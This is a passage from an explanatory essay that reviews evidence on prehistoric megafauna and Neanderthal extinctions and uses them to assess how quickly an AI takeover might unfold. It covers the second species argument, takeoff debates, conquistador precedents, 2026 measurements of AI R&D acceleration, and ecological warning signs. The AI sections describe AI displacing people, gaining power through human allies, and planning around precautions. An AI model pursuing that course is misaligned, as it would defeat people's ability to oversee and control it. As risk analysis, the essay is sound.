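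Svenning and colleagues go further and see little sign even of an interaction between people and climate. They cite five global statistical studies that gave climate a small or negligible role. One of these, described in the University of Gothenburg's *Humans, not climate, have driven rapidly rising mammal extinction rate*, found that human impact could explain 96% of mammal extinctions over the last hundred thousand years. The studies are not fully independent of one another or of the review, because Svenning co-wrote two of them and they draw on much of the same fossil record.

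Genetic evidence from 139 surviving species of large mammal suggests that more than 90% declined sharply, starting between 76,000 and 32,000 years ago, and that the largest species declined most. Gaps in the fossil record would not easily explain this. However, as with the genetic evidence for a late Neanderthal decline, some of these apparent declines could be populations splitting into isolated groups, which a worse climate could also cause.

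### How the field divides

Researchers disagree about what caused the megafauna extinctions much more than the global studies suggest. *The state of the late Quaternary megafauna extinction debate* (2025), a systematic review led by Mathew Stewart, examined 360 papers published between 1959 and 2024. Researchers identified people as the main cause in 82 of them, climate in 82, and a mixture in 71. In about a third, they gave no main cause.

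Opinion varied by field and region. In ecology journals, 36% of papers favoured people as the main cause and 17% favoured climate. In journals of Quaternary science, which covers the last 2.6 million years, 15% favoured people and 31% climate. Most archaeology papers (58%) did not name a main cause. Almost all studies of islands blamed people, whereas climate was the most common explanation for Eurasia and the Arctic.

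The share of papers favouring climate peaked at 44% in 2010–2014 and has since fallen to 28%. Over the same period, the share favouring a combination of causes rose from 19% to 35%, while the share blaming people stayed at around 38%. These shares seem to leave out papers that named no main cause.

A count of papers measures opinion, and it gives a weak paper as much weight as a strong one. The review is more useful as a description of the evidence. About a third of Australia's extinct megafauna species and several of North America's have no dates at all. Much of the interior of Australia and Eurasia remains unexplored. Critics have also found errors in the datasets behind some global studies, and even a sophisticated statistical method can't correct a date that is wrong or missing.

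Stewart had argued in 2021 that cooling explained the North American losses, and Svenning has long argued that humans were responsible, so neither reviewer is neutral. Svenning's review explains the global pattern better, because no climate hypothesis accounts for all three of its features: the size of the victims, the staggered dates of their extinction and their survival through earlier ice ages. Stewart's review gives good reason not to extend that conclusion to every species. People could have been necessary for most of the losses worldwide without having caused the extinction of a particular species of camel or kangaroo.

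### Why Africa kept its giants

Africa lost only 10 of its 48 genera of large mammals, and it still has elephants, rhinos, hippos and giraffes. The usual explanation is that its animals had time to adapt because they evolved alongside hominins whose hunting improved slowly. Sandom and colleagues mention two alternatives. Earlier hominins may already have eliminated the most vulnerable species, or diseases that had evolved alongside people may have kept the human population low.

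If long exposure to hominins protected animals, losses should have been lightest where hominins had lived longest. The continental figures fit this well, and southern Asia, which hominins reached early, kept elephants and rhinos. Europe is harder to explain, because Neanderthals hunted straight-tusked elephants there 125,000 years ago, yet Cardini notes that it lost all its land animals heavier than a tonne. The hypothesis could still hold if exposure to sparse groups of Neanderthals did not prepare animals for a denser population that arrived suddenly, but researchers can't easily test that added assumption.

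It is also unclear what the adaptation was. Wariness seems the most obvious candidate, but animals may not need hundreds of thousands of years to acquire it, since moose mothers became warier within a generation of wolves returning. Svenning and colleagues suggest smaller bodies and faster reproduction, which modern hunting can favour, but African elephants survived even though they are large and breed slowly.

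Giant tortoises are some evidence that Africa lost its vulnerable species early. A tortoise can't outrun a hominin, and most of its other defences don't work against one with a stone. The largest tortoises disappeared first from Africa, more than 780,000 years ago, and soon afterwards from mainland Eurasia. Australia, the Americas and many islands lost theirs much later, roughly in the order in which people arrived. Sabretooth cats also disappeared early from Africa. Stanford University reports that Felisa Smith and colleagues detected human effects on mammal size before the migration out of Africa.

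The evidence from large African plant-eaters supports this explanation less well. Cantalapiedra and colleagues attributed the animals' long decline to a failure to produce new species as Africa became drier, which doesn't look like hunters removing easy prey. Early losses may therefore explain the missing tortoises and perhaps the carnivores, but they don't explain why so many elephants and rhinos survived.

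Africa has so many large animals today that its history looks more exceptional than it was. Cardini points out that before the extinctions, South America's plant-eating megafauna were larger on average than Africa's. Africa also lost an elephant species, a giant buffalo and a giant warthog, and Aarhus University says the African losses followed cultural advances among people who already lived there. The link between animals' exposure to humans and their survival is well supported. The most popular explanation is that prey adapted, but there is little direct evidence for either adaptation or disease.

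### The brains of the animals that died out

The animals' intelligence might have mattered as well as the people's. In *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction*, Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues (2022) compared 291 living mammal species with 50 extinct ones. They estimated brain size from the space inside the skull and asked whether survivors had larger brains than extinct species of the same weight.

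Survivors' brains were 83% larger for their body size than those of extinct species when the team fitted a single relationship between brain and body size to all the species. The difference fell to 53% when they allowed for differences between broad groups such as carnivores and primates, and to 14% when they corrected for the full family tree. Most of the raw difference therefore came from small-brained groups, such as sloths and large marsupials, dying out together. Body size mattered most, explaining about 81% of the variation in which species survived once the model allowed for ancestry. Adding brain size raised this to 84%.

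Even the remaining difference may not be an effect of intelligence. Many of the small-brained species lived in South America and Australia, where *Homo sapiens* was the first human to arrive, and the models did not include continent as a separate factor. Elephants and their relatives are another difficulty, because they had large brains for their size but died out at almost the same rate as plant-eaters in general. Svenning and colleagues list 15 of these species above a tonne, of which 12 (80%) died out, compared with 81% of all plant-eaters of that weight.

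Cleverer prey may have had slightly better odds of survival, but being smaller or breeding faster helped far more. Dembitzer and colleagues plausibly suggest that larger brains helped animals remember where to find water and respond to new threats, though remembering a waterhole would not have helped much if hunters were waiting there. Among prehistoric birds, Lemoine and colleagues found no significant effect of brain size.

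### Cases chosen by their outcome

All the cases in the table are there because people eventually became dominant. They can't show how often a cognitive advantage leads to dominance, since cases where little happened would have attracted less attention. Stewart's review found that research on the extinctions is concentrated in the regions with the heaviest losses, and that little of it covers mainland Africa.

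The missing cases include the early groups of *Homo sapiens* that left Africa and disappeared, and the islands where Louys and colleagues found little damage. The islands are particularly useful because the study selected them by whether people had lived there, not by what happened next. The study has its own bias, since an island with few fossils can appear to have lost nothing. Even so, it suggests that a list of famous extinctions greatly exaggerates how regularly extinctions followed people's arrival.

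Choosing cases by outcome also makes the typical lag look too short, because we can measure a lag only after the effect has happened, so longer lags are more likely to be left out. A table of extinctions omits African elephants, which have survived alongside *Homo sapiens* for about 300,000 years, and the bison and moose that survived in North America. Statisticians call such cases censored, because we know only that the lag is longer than the time that has passed so far.

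This bias affects the comparison between New Zealand and Australia less. People became dominant in both, so choosing cases on that basis doesn't explain why one took so much longer. If anything, including the censored cases would widen the range of speeds.

Finally, the newcomer in every case is *Homo sapiens*, with the same slow childhood, the same ability to eat almost anything and the same limit on how fast a population can grow. The ten rows in the table are therefore not ten independent pieces of evidence about what happens when a more intelligent species meets less intelligent ones. They show how much the speed can vary when the newcomer stays the same, but not how much it would vary with a different kind of newcomer.

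## What the record implies about the speed of an AI takeover

AI would be a different kind of newcomer from *Homo sapiens* because people are building it and it has no childhood, diet or birth rate. Human history may still be a useful guide to how fast AI could take control, depending on how well the second species argument holds up. In 2019 the computer scientist Stuart Russell called the underlying question the gorilla problem: whether people can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are.

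### The argument in premises

AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (2024) breaks the argument into four steps:

1. People dominate other animals mainly because they are better at thinking and coordinating.
2. So another "species" with abilities superior to people's would come to dominate them in the same way.
3. AI will in effect be such a species.
4. AI will therefore dominate people.

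Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, called this the "second species" argument and admitted that the short version relies on vague concepts. In a longer version, Ngo argues that without a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance that people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves, that these AIs will pursue large-scale goals, that those goals will conflict with ours, and that the AIs will gain control of humanity's future. None of these claims is about other animals. The history of our species mainly helps to make the claim about control believable, so the risk could be real even if the comparison with early humans fails.

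The first premise could mean that superior cognition was necessary for human dominance, or that it was enough. The evidence that it was necessary is fairly good, since neither chimpanzees nor earlier humans affected the world nearly as much.

The second step requires superior abilities to be enough for dominance, and several cases count against that. The *Homo sapiens* groups at Skhul, Qafzeh and Ranis, for example, did not last. These cases are compatible with a weaker premise, that a species with superior abilities will probably become dominant if it has enough time and becomes numerous enough. But that premise leaves open how long this would take.

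### Does intelligence lead to dominance?

AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024) points out that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but don't seem to dominate them. The extinctions fit this objection, since brain size made little difference to which animals survived. The natural reply is that intelligence brings dominance only above a threshold, where a species can build on what earlier generations learned. Elephants are below that threshold, so their greater intelligence gives them little advantage over moths.

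That reply creates a new problem, because people are already above the threshold. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, argues that symbolic language and cumulative technology were steps from nothing to something, which can't happen twice. AI could improve on our physics or energy supply, but it couldn't repeat the step from having no physics to having some. Vinding also uses chess to argue that there may be less room above the best humans than people assume. A beginner has a rating of about 300, the highest human rating is 2,882, and one estimate puts the best possible player at around 3,600.

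By the standard rating formula, however, a player 718 points behind can expect to score only

1/(1 + 10^(718/400)) ≈ 1.6%

of the available points. A gap much smaller than the one between a beginner and a champion would therefore still mean losing almost every game. Neanderthals also probably had cumulative culture, and *Homo sapiens* replaced them anyway. So one side can prevail when both are above the threshold, though in that case the decisive difference may have been in numbers and contact between groups.

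A related objection is that people's power came from shared culture rather than individual intelligence. The cases support this quite strongly, because the speed and scale of people's impact changed far more than their brains did. But this is only partly reassuring, because AI systems can also share knowledge. If a group's advantage comes from what its members store and pass on, many AI systems together could have that advantage even if each was no cleverer than a person.

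The cognitive abilities that mattered in the historical cases were those that let a population grow, keep its skills and cooperate over long distances. Specifying them helps answer the complaint that "cognitive abilities" is too vague. A calculator is better at arithmetic than any person, but that gives it no power over people. Similarly, the argument would apply poorly to an AI that was superhuman at mathematics but lacked the abilities that mattered in the historical cases.

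Yann LeCun, then the head of AI research at Meta, made a different objection on social media, arguing that intelligence and the drive to dominate are separate. He said evolution gave that drive to some social animals, including chimpanzees and people, but not to orangutans, which are clever but solitary. He added that the cleverest people don't usually run things, and that many politicians have staff who are smarter than they are. He expects engineers to design AI to be like those staff.

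LeCun is right that intelligence and the desire to dominate are separate, but most of the species in this history disappeared without anyone wanting to dominate them. Moa hunters, for example, wanted food. An AI with no desire for power could similarly displace people if it pursued a goal that needed the same land, energy or money. Comparing AI to a politician's staff also assumes that engineers can reliably make AI loyal. And unlike an AI, a human adviser depends on a salary and can't copy himself.

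### The short step from ape to human

The most common argument for a fast takeoff also relies on human evolution. Human and chimpanzee ancestors separated only a few million years ago, and human brains are three or four times as large as chimpanzee brains, with few obvious changes in basic design. Yet humans have built cities and spacecraft. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, takes this as evidence that a modest change in an AI's design or size could produce an enormous jump in its abilities.

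Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technology, science or culture. Simple changes that would have made them much better at these things could therefore have gone unused for millions of years. Once culture became an advantage, selection shifted towards it and progress looked sudden. AI developers are always trying to make their systems useful, so they should find such changes gradually, and usefulness should rise more smoothly.

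Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020) notes that this reply holds only if simple changes were available to chimpanzees and developers keep pursuing all the simple but powerful changes to AI. Ngo roughly estimated the probabilities of these conditions at 50% and 30%, respectively. If they are independent, the chance that both are true is 15%.

One of Ngo's doubts is that culture might have become valuable abruptly even under steady selection. If each attempt to copy a skill succeeds with probability *p*, the average chain of copies has a length of

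1/(1 − *p*)

This is 10 when *p* is 90% and 20 when it is 95%. A small improvement in copying can therefore double how long a skill lasts. In Henrich's model, a small improvement could also shift a population from losing skills to gaining them. Ngo also doubts that developers are as thorough as Christiano assumes. The field dismissed neural networks for years, and probably nobody would have predicted, before seeing an example, how much culture could do for an ape.

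Archaeology supports Christiano on one important point, because most of the growth in human power came long after brains reached their present size. Comparing a chimpanzee with a modern engineer therefore credits the brain with much of what people learned later. But a smooth takeoff needn't be slow, and Ngo points out that even Christiano expected a much faster one than mainstream forecasters did.

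In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) attributes the sudden success of humans to culture, which preserves some of what people learn. Other animals lose nearly all of their knowledge when they die. Pope assumes that a brain makes two small updates a second, or about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one per generation. Even if culture preserved only one part in 10,000 of what people learned, it would advance about 100,000 times faster than their genes.

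On this view, culture let humans pass on a huge amount of learning that had previously been lost with each generation, and this change can happen only once. AI training has no comparable loss to fix, because developers already use most of their computing power to train a few large models on accumulated human knowledge, and they keep the results.

Jan Kulveit disputes this account of evolution in *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* (2023). Animals already had several ways to pass on more than genes, including teaching, imitation and changes to their surroundings, such as beaver dams. If passing on learning offered such large gains, it is odd that evolution left them unused. Kulveit suggests that the key event may instead have been the start of cultural evolution, a second search process that discovered things like fire and trade. It might have begun with as little as one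 lucky piece of information, in which case a sudden jump in AI would be harder to rule out. Kulveit also thinks current AI learns inefficiently. For example, GPT-4 forgot what a user had taught it as soon as the user opened a new chat.

If cumulative culture began around 600,000 years ago, neither a sudden release of stored learning nor a lucky discovery easily explains why the lasting expansion came half a million years later. For most of that time, people must have preserved far less than one part in 10,000 of what they learned, or kept losing what they had gained. Kulveit's more modest claim, that nobody understands the process well enough to draw firm conclusions about AI, is therefore the most convincing part of the exchange.

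Pope also accepts that takeoff could be fast for other reasons. AIs could speed up AI research, or seek out new training data that teaches them useful skills. Pope expects both to be less abrupt than the arrival of human culture and easier to study in advance. Neither depends on what happened to apes, so evidence about them has to come from studying AI.

### The conquistadors

Human conquests of other humans are a much faster precedent. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes three from the early 16th century. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and by 1521 he had conquered the Aztec capital, a city of more than 200,000 people. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured the emperor. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese troops, seized strategic ports around the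 Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513.

Kokotajlo thinks they succeeded because they had somewhat better technology and more experience dealing with unfamiliar peoples. An AI might similarly need only a moderate advantage over its opponents, and could begin with very few resources. However, both sides were *Homo sapiens*, so these cases are not evidence about the effects of a difference in intelligence between species.

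One objection is that disease helped the conquerors. Smallpox spread through Mexico during the war, and a plague and a civil war had weakened the Incas before Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo first responded by limiting his conclusion to times of chaos, then dropped that limit after reading three long history books. The best reply is Afonso, the only one of these conquerors to succeed without an epidemic. He had no help from a civil war either, but his aims were the least ambitious, since he wanted only ports.

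The number of local allies is a bigger problem for the idea that a tiny force conquered an empire. In the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, so the Spanish made up roughly 1% of his side. Kokotajlo, in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* (2020), treats these alliances as part of the explanation for the conquest. On this account, takeover is a diplomatic process in which each victory brings more allies for the next one. An AI could likewise gain power by helping some people against others, without fighting humanity as a whole.

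Full control took much longer than the first victories. The Spanish initially ruled through local elites and existing systems of tribute, and the Incas continued to resist until 1572, 40 years after Pizarro arrived. AI Impacts adds that most colonised countries eventually regained their independence. That is a fair reason not to equate conquest with extinction. But colonised peoples could learn to use their rulers' weapons and institutions, and people might not be able to catch up with AI in the same way.

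These cases also have a selection problem, because a search for successful conquerors will tend to find them. Kokotajlo argues that three such conquerors from one small region can't be a coincidence, and says he predicted a third example before looking for one. But when asked about failures, he guessed that perhaps six to twelve expeditions had wandered around the Americas and starved, and said that Cortés and Pizarro had nearly done the same.

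### How AI differs from early humans

The most important difference is probably that AI can be copied. Growth in the number of newcomers best explained why some extinctions were much faster than others. Even at 3.4% a year, the rate in Martin's model, a human population takes about 20 years to double. An AI can double its numbers as soon as someone supplies enough chips to run the copies. It can also process text much faster than a person, and it starts with a large part of what people have written. Early *Homo sapiens* had to accumulate knowledge from almost nothing, so the long delay in Africa probably has no equivalent for AI.

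Other differences would slow AI down. The settlers of New Zealand depended on moa only for food. AI needs people to generate electricity, make chips and repair machines, and if it eliminated them today it would soon stop working. That dependence will last until machines can do these jobs. It also limits copying, because once the spare chips run out, the number of copies can grow only as fast as factories and power stations allow.

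AI also needs permission to use money, computers and weapons, unless it can get around the restrictions. Developers can test and retrain a model before they release it, whereas Neanderthals had no say in what kind of people arrived. But companies and governments have strong reasons to grant permission when AI is useful, so people could lose control gradually, without any attack.

Finally, people can foresee the danger. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, along with scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic, have warned that automating AI research could cause an intelligence explosion and have urged governments to act. No other species in this history could have issued such a warning. The philosopher Nick Bostrom asked why chimpanzees and Neanderthals had never found humanity's off switch, and answered that people anticipate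 threats and plan around them. This ability currently gives people an advantage over AI, but a sufficiently capable AI could plan around our precautions too.

The first group of differences mostly shortens the time AI would need to take over once it could manage without people, while the second mostly lengthens the time before it could. AI could therefore depend on people for a long period, after which they could lose control of it very quickly. An average speed would describe neither part well.

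### Converting ancient time into AI time

One could try to allow for AI's greater speed by counting generations instead of years. The shortest overlap that Higham's team calculated between Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* in Europe was 2,600 years, and about 7,000 years passed between the main interbreeding of the two groups and the Neanderthals' disappearance. At 25 years per generation, those periods lasted 104 and 280 generations.

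Four months is a reasonable length for a generation of AI models. The AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, estimated in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. At three model generations a year, the 104 to 280 human generations it took to replace the Neanderthals convert to 35 to 93 years. The moa lasted six to eight human generations after people arrived, depending on whether a generation is 29 or 25 years, which converts to only two or three years.

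Other units are just as defensible and give very different answers. The table also converts by thinking time, assuming an AI that thinks ten times as fast as a person, and by growth of the world economy. The last row uses Hanson's doubling times of 224,000 years for the hunting economy and 909 years for the farming economy, and the 19 years that world product took to double after 2000.

| Unit that stays the same | Neanderthals in Europe | Moa |
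| --- | --- | --- |
| Calendar years | 2,600–7,000 years | 180–210 years |
| Thinking time | 260–700 years | 18–21 years |
| Generations (25 years become four months) | 35–93 years | 2.4–2.8 years |
| Doublings of the world economy | 3–7 months | about 4 years |

The results for Neanderthals range from a few months to 7,000 years, depending on the unit. Measured in economic doublings, the moa took longer to disappear than the Neanderthals, because the world economy was growing much faster by the 13th century. Someone can therefore choose a unit that gives the takeover speed they expect, whether decades or months, without making an arithmetic mistake.

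The right unit of time depends on what would limit the pace. Human generations mattered in the earlier cases because people could multiply only by having children. A new AI model differs from a birth because developers can make many copies of a model without waiting for the next one, and each model is usually more capable than the last. If the number of copies limits the pace, the growth formula from the first section is more useful. Going from 1:100 to 100:1 takes 13.3 doublings, or 6.6 years if the copies double every six months relative to their rivals. But if the pace depends on how quickly governments and companies hand over power, calendar years are the better unit.

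### Direct evidence from 2026

Measurements of AI progress are better evidence about takeoff speed than AI timelines estimated from extinction dates. The most important measurements so far are in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator, spent 11 weeks examining internal data at the AI developer Anthropic and interviewed about 15 of its staff. It concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

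Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on an index combining many benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

That 80% is hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, and METR acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that many of the tasks have clear answers, so progress on messier work could be slower. But unreleased models strengthen the case. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that public models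 alone could suggest a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, but that the internal models rule this out. METR also found no clear bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. A separate update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

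Doubling the overall rate of progress requires much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside more computing power, so algorithmic progress must have become two to three times faster. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power matter equally, algorithmic progress is proportional to

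√(labour × computing power)

With computing power held constant, doubling or tripling the pace of progress requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 times because the easiest discoveries run out, which is close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic staff informally report. These estimates assume that labour and computing power matter equally. If labour had an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, the same speed-up would need only about 2.7 to 4.8 times as much labour. Pope thought this feedback loop could cause a fast takeoff, an argument that doesn't depend on the evolutionary analogy.

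METR's assessment persuaded some forecasters to expect a takeoff much sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI alone has sped up progress to 1.7 times its earlier rate, roughly what METR's figures imply (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). They write for the AI Futures Project, whose "AI 2027" scenario described AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. All of them now think that AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

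These forecasts have changed quickly. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. By November the group thought AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of so large a speed-up by then had been under 4% even in the group's most aggressive model. Updating on new evidence is sensible, but forecasts that moved this far in a few months could move again.

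Forecasts of what AI will be able to do also don't show when people would lose control of it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, even though those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. An AI could become better than any human researcher in 2027 and still depend on people for years to supply its electricity and chips. Kokotajlo nevertheless thinks people will probably lose control within a couple of years unless AI companies slow down substantially.

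Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more sceptical about the speed. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil puts the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. They disagree mainly about whether AI could keep improving itself with a fixed supply of chips and data. Erdil thinks there isn't enough evidence that this feedback loop would continue for long, and gives a median date of 2040 for full automation.

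The writer Ramez Naam also argued against an imminent explosion in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). The economist Noah Smith, who published that essay, has since suggested in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that an explosion may be the wrong frame for discussing AI safety. Erdil and Kokotajlo don't consider the difference between their probabilities very large, and they agree that even the lower one is high enough to require a serious plan.

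## Warning signs: what the losing side could have noticed

A warning is useful only if it comes early enough to change the outcome. In most of these cases, the earliest signs were changes in the newcomers, such as growing numbers or a new way of life. The condition of the losing population was a poorer guide, because some populations looked healthy until shortly before the end, and others had worrying symptoms for thousands of years before anything happened to them.

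### Steller's sea cow

People wrote about Steller's sea cow while it was disappearing, which nobody did for the mammoths or the moa. The German naturalist Georg Steller first described it in 1741, after his ship was wrecked on Bering Island, off the Pacific coast of Russia. It was a toothless, kelp-eating relative of the dugong, and Davis, in *Steller's sea cow*, gives its size as up to 10 metres and 11 tonnes. Fur traders soon came for sea otters and killed sea cows for food. The species was extinct by 1768, 27 years after Steller described it.

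By 1741, the sea cow's shrunken range was already a warning sign. Estes, Burdin and Doak (2016) explain in *Sea otters, kelp forests, and the extinction of Steller's sea cow* that sea cows had once lived along the North Pacific coast from Japan to Mexico. By Steller's time they were abundant only around the Commander Islands, the uninhabited group that includes Bering Island. The researchers take this as evidence that people had eliminated them elsewhere. Steller, however, thought the supply was endless and could feed a fur-hunting post, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Skeleton of a Massive Extinct Sea Cow Found on Siberian Island*. He could see large herds but probably didn't know that hardly any others remained.

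Turvey and Risley (2006), in *Modelling the extinction of Steller's sea cow*, estimated the effect of hunting from expedition records and the breeding rate of dugongs. Black (2010), in *Sea Otters, Hunters, and Steller's Sea Cows*, reports that a population of 1,500 could have withstood the loss of about 17 animals a year, but hunters killed about 123. At that rate, 1,500 sea cows would have lasted only until 1756, so Turvey and Risley infer that there were about 2,900 at the start. Black notes that these figures depend on a 19th-century naturalist's rough guesses. Hunters were still killing too many even if those guesses were several times too high.

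Someone eventually noticed the sea cow's decline. Weinstein and Patton (2000), in *Hydrodamalis gigas*, cite an observer named Yakovlev, who said that an order of 27 November 1755 banned sea cow hunting on the islands and that the animals were already extremely rare.

### When the loss is already certain

The ban may have come too late even if everyone obeyed it. By 1753, sea otters around the Commander Islands were probably functionally extinct, meaning too rare to fill their role in the ecosystem. Hunters reported taking 8,226 of them, but only 25 after 1753.

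Otters eat sea urchins, and sea urchins eat kelp. Estes and his colleagues infer that urchins multiplied as the otters disappeared and had destroyed most of the kelp by about 1750. They then used data on starving dugongs to model what would have happened to 1,500 sea cows without hunting. On average, only one was left in 1768.

If that is right, the sea cows had an extinction debt, meaning past changes had already made their extinction inevitable while the species was still alive. The team calculate that a death rate of 31% a year would have left about one survivor by 1768. At that rate, about 235 of the 1,500 would still have been alive when the ban came in 1755. To save the sea cows, someone would have had to protect the otters years earlier.

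Turvey and Risley think the loss of otters probably didn't contribute to the extinction of Steller's sea cow, and nobody recorded the state of the kelp at the time. Hunting was probably enough by itself. But there is good evidence that kelp collapses without otters, because ecologists watched it happen in the nearby Aleutian Islands in the 1990s. By 1994 the otters were declining and urchin density had risen by about half, but the kelp had not measurably changed. By 1997 kelp density had fallen to a tenth of its former level, but for several years anyone monitoring only the kelp would have seen nothing wrong.

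Hunting can also create an extinction debt. In Surovell's simulation from the first section, when about two-thirds of the herd was still alive, it was already going to die out unless people hunted less.

### Signs in the losing population

A species' range can start shrinking long before it dies out. *Millennial processes of population decline, range contraction and near extinction* reconstructs 21,000 years of European bison history and attributes the animals' long retreat to warming and human pressure together. The last wild bison died in the 1920s, but a few survived in zoos, and breeders have since returned herds to several countries. A long decline can therefore leave time for a rescue if someone is willing to attempt it.

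But a range that shrinks can expand again. Neanderthals seem to have spread back across Europe after their earlier retreat to southwestern France. An observer could not have told from a retreat alone whether it would be temporary, like this one, or final, like a later one.

Broken links between groups are an equally ambiguous sign. Isolated Neanderthal bands died out more often in simulations, but Neanderthals in the Altai were already living in tiny, inbred groups some 70,000 years before the species disappeared. Failure to recover after a bad period is a more specific sign, since both Neanderthals and Australia's large animals had recovered from earlier ones. But nobody can recognise this failure until the recovery is overdue, and by then newcomers may occupy the land.

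Falling numbers are sometimes a warning sign long before extinction. In Indiana, spores of fungi that grow on the dung of large herbivores began to decline more than 1,000 years before the first Clovis points. The warning was much shorter in New Zealand, where the last moa died only about 50 years after moa became too scarce to be worth hunting.

The genomes of late Neanderthals from Belgium show little sign of decline, so they gave no clear warning. The sea cow's genome is misleading in the opposite way, because it does show signs of decline, but these seem to predate human contact. In *Steller’s sea cow genome suggests this species began going extinct*, Sharko and colleagues (2021) found that the last population had about as little genetic diversity as the last mammoths on Wrangel Island. They infer that the species was declining long before people reached the region.

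In *Steller's sea cow uncertain history illustrates importance of ecological context*, Campos, Bullen and colleagues (2022) object that the genome came from one isolated island population. They think the apparent crash around 400,000 years ago more likely shows when deep water cut that population off from the rest. Either way, sea cows survived for hundreds of thousands of years after the supposed warning.

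### Shifting baselines

People also tend to take the conditions they grew up with as normal, so no generation notices the full loss. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly named this shifting baseline syndrome in 1995. If a herd shrinks by 2% a year, a person who watches it for 25 years sees it fall by 40%. After a century, when everyone who saw the original herd has died, it has fallen by 87%.

In 2005 Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues tested this by interviewing three generations of fishers in Mexico's Gulf of California. The oldest named five times as many depleted species as the youngest. Memories are unreliable, but poor memory alone seems unlikely to produce such a large difference between generations.

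The sea cow disappeared too quickly for fading knowledge to explain why hunters didn't stop, but people's knowledge of it did fade soon afterwards. Stejneger, in *Investigations Relating to the Date of the Extermination of Steller’s Sea-Cow* (1884), cites a 1772 journal that lists the island's large sea mammals but omits the sea cow. Two islanders later told Stejneger about an animal they had seen in the 1840s and taken for a sea cow. Stejneger concluded from their description that it was probably a narwhal.

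Hunters may also not have known that a species could go extinct. The Atlantic (2017) reports that the sea cow's disappearance helped persuade European biologists that this was possible. A naturalist listed the sea cow among the lost animals in 1812, 44 years after the last sighting.

### Slowing recovery as an alarm

Ecologists have looked for a warning that doesn't depend on memory or on knowing the cause of a decline. The best-known candidate is critical slowing down. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) explains that some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. Each measurement is then more like the previous one, and the swings become larger. Researchers can look for both patterns in a series of counts.

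A hunted herd shows how this works. Suppose people kill *H* animals a year, *M* is the most the herd can replace, and *r* is its maximum growth rate. The time it takes the herd to make up most of a small loss is roughly

1/(*r* × √(1 − *H*/*M*)) years

For the herd in Surovell's simulation, where *r* is 14%, the recovery time is 7 years without hunting, 10 years when hunters take half of *M*, and 23 years when they take nine-tenths. It becomes infinite at *M*, so recovery does slow before the herd collapses. But the simulated human population grows so quickly that the kill rises from nine-tenths of *M* to *M* in about 19 years, so anyone who waited 23 years to measure the recovery would learn of the slowdown too late.

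Clements and Ozgul (2016), in *Rate of forcing and the forecastability of critical transitions*, note that in nonbiological systems the strength of the warning signal depends partly on the speed of the transition. Some collapses give no warning, and Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes list as causes sudden external shocks, random events that push a system past its tipping point early, and conditions that change faster than the system can follow. The arrival of a new hunter could easily be a sudden shock or a change too fast for the system to follow.

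False alarms are also common. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always show the signals although no collapse is coming.

In *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (2023), O'Brien, Deb and colleagues tested early warning signals on plankton records from nine lakes. They identified which records contained a true tipping point, then checked whether each method could predict it from the earlier data. Most indicators did no better than chance. The best general approach, which combined several species, was right 71% of the time on yearly data, though the 95% interval ran from 47% to 87%.

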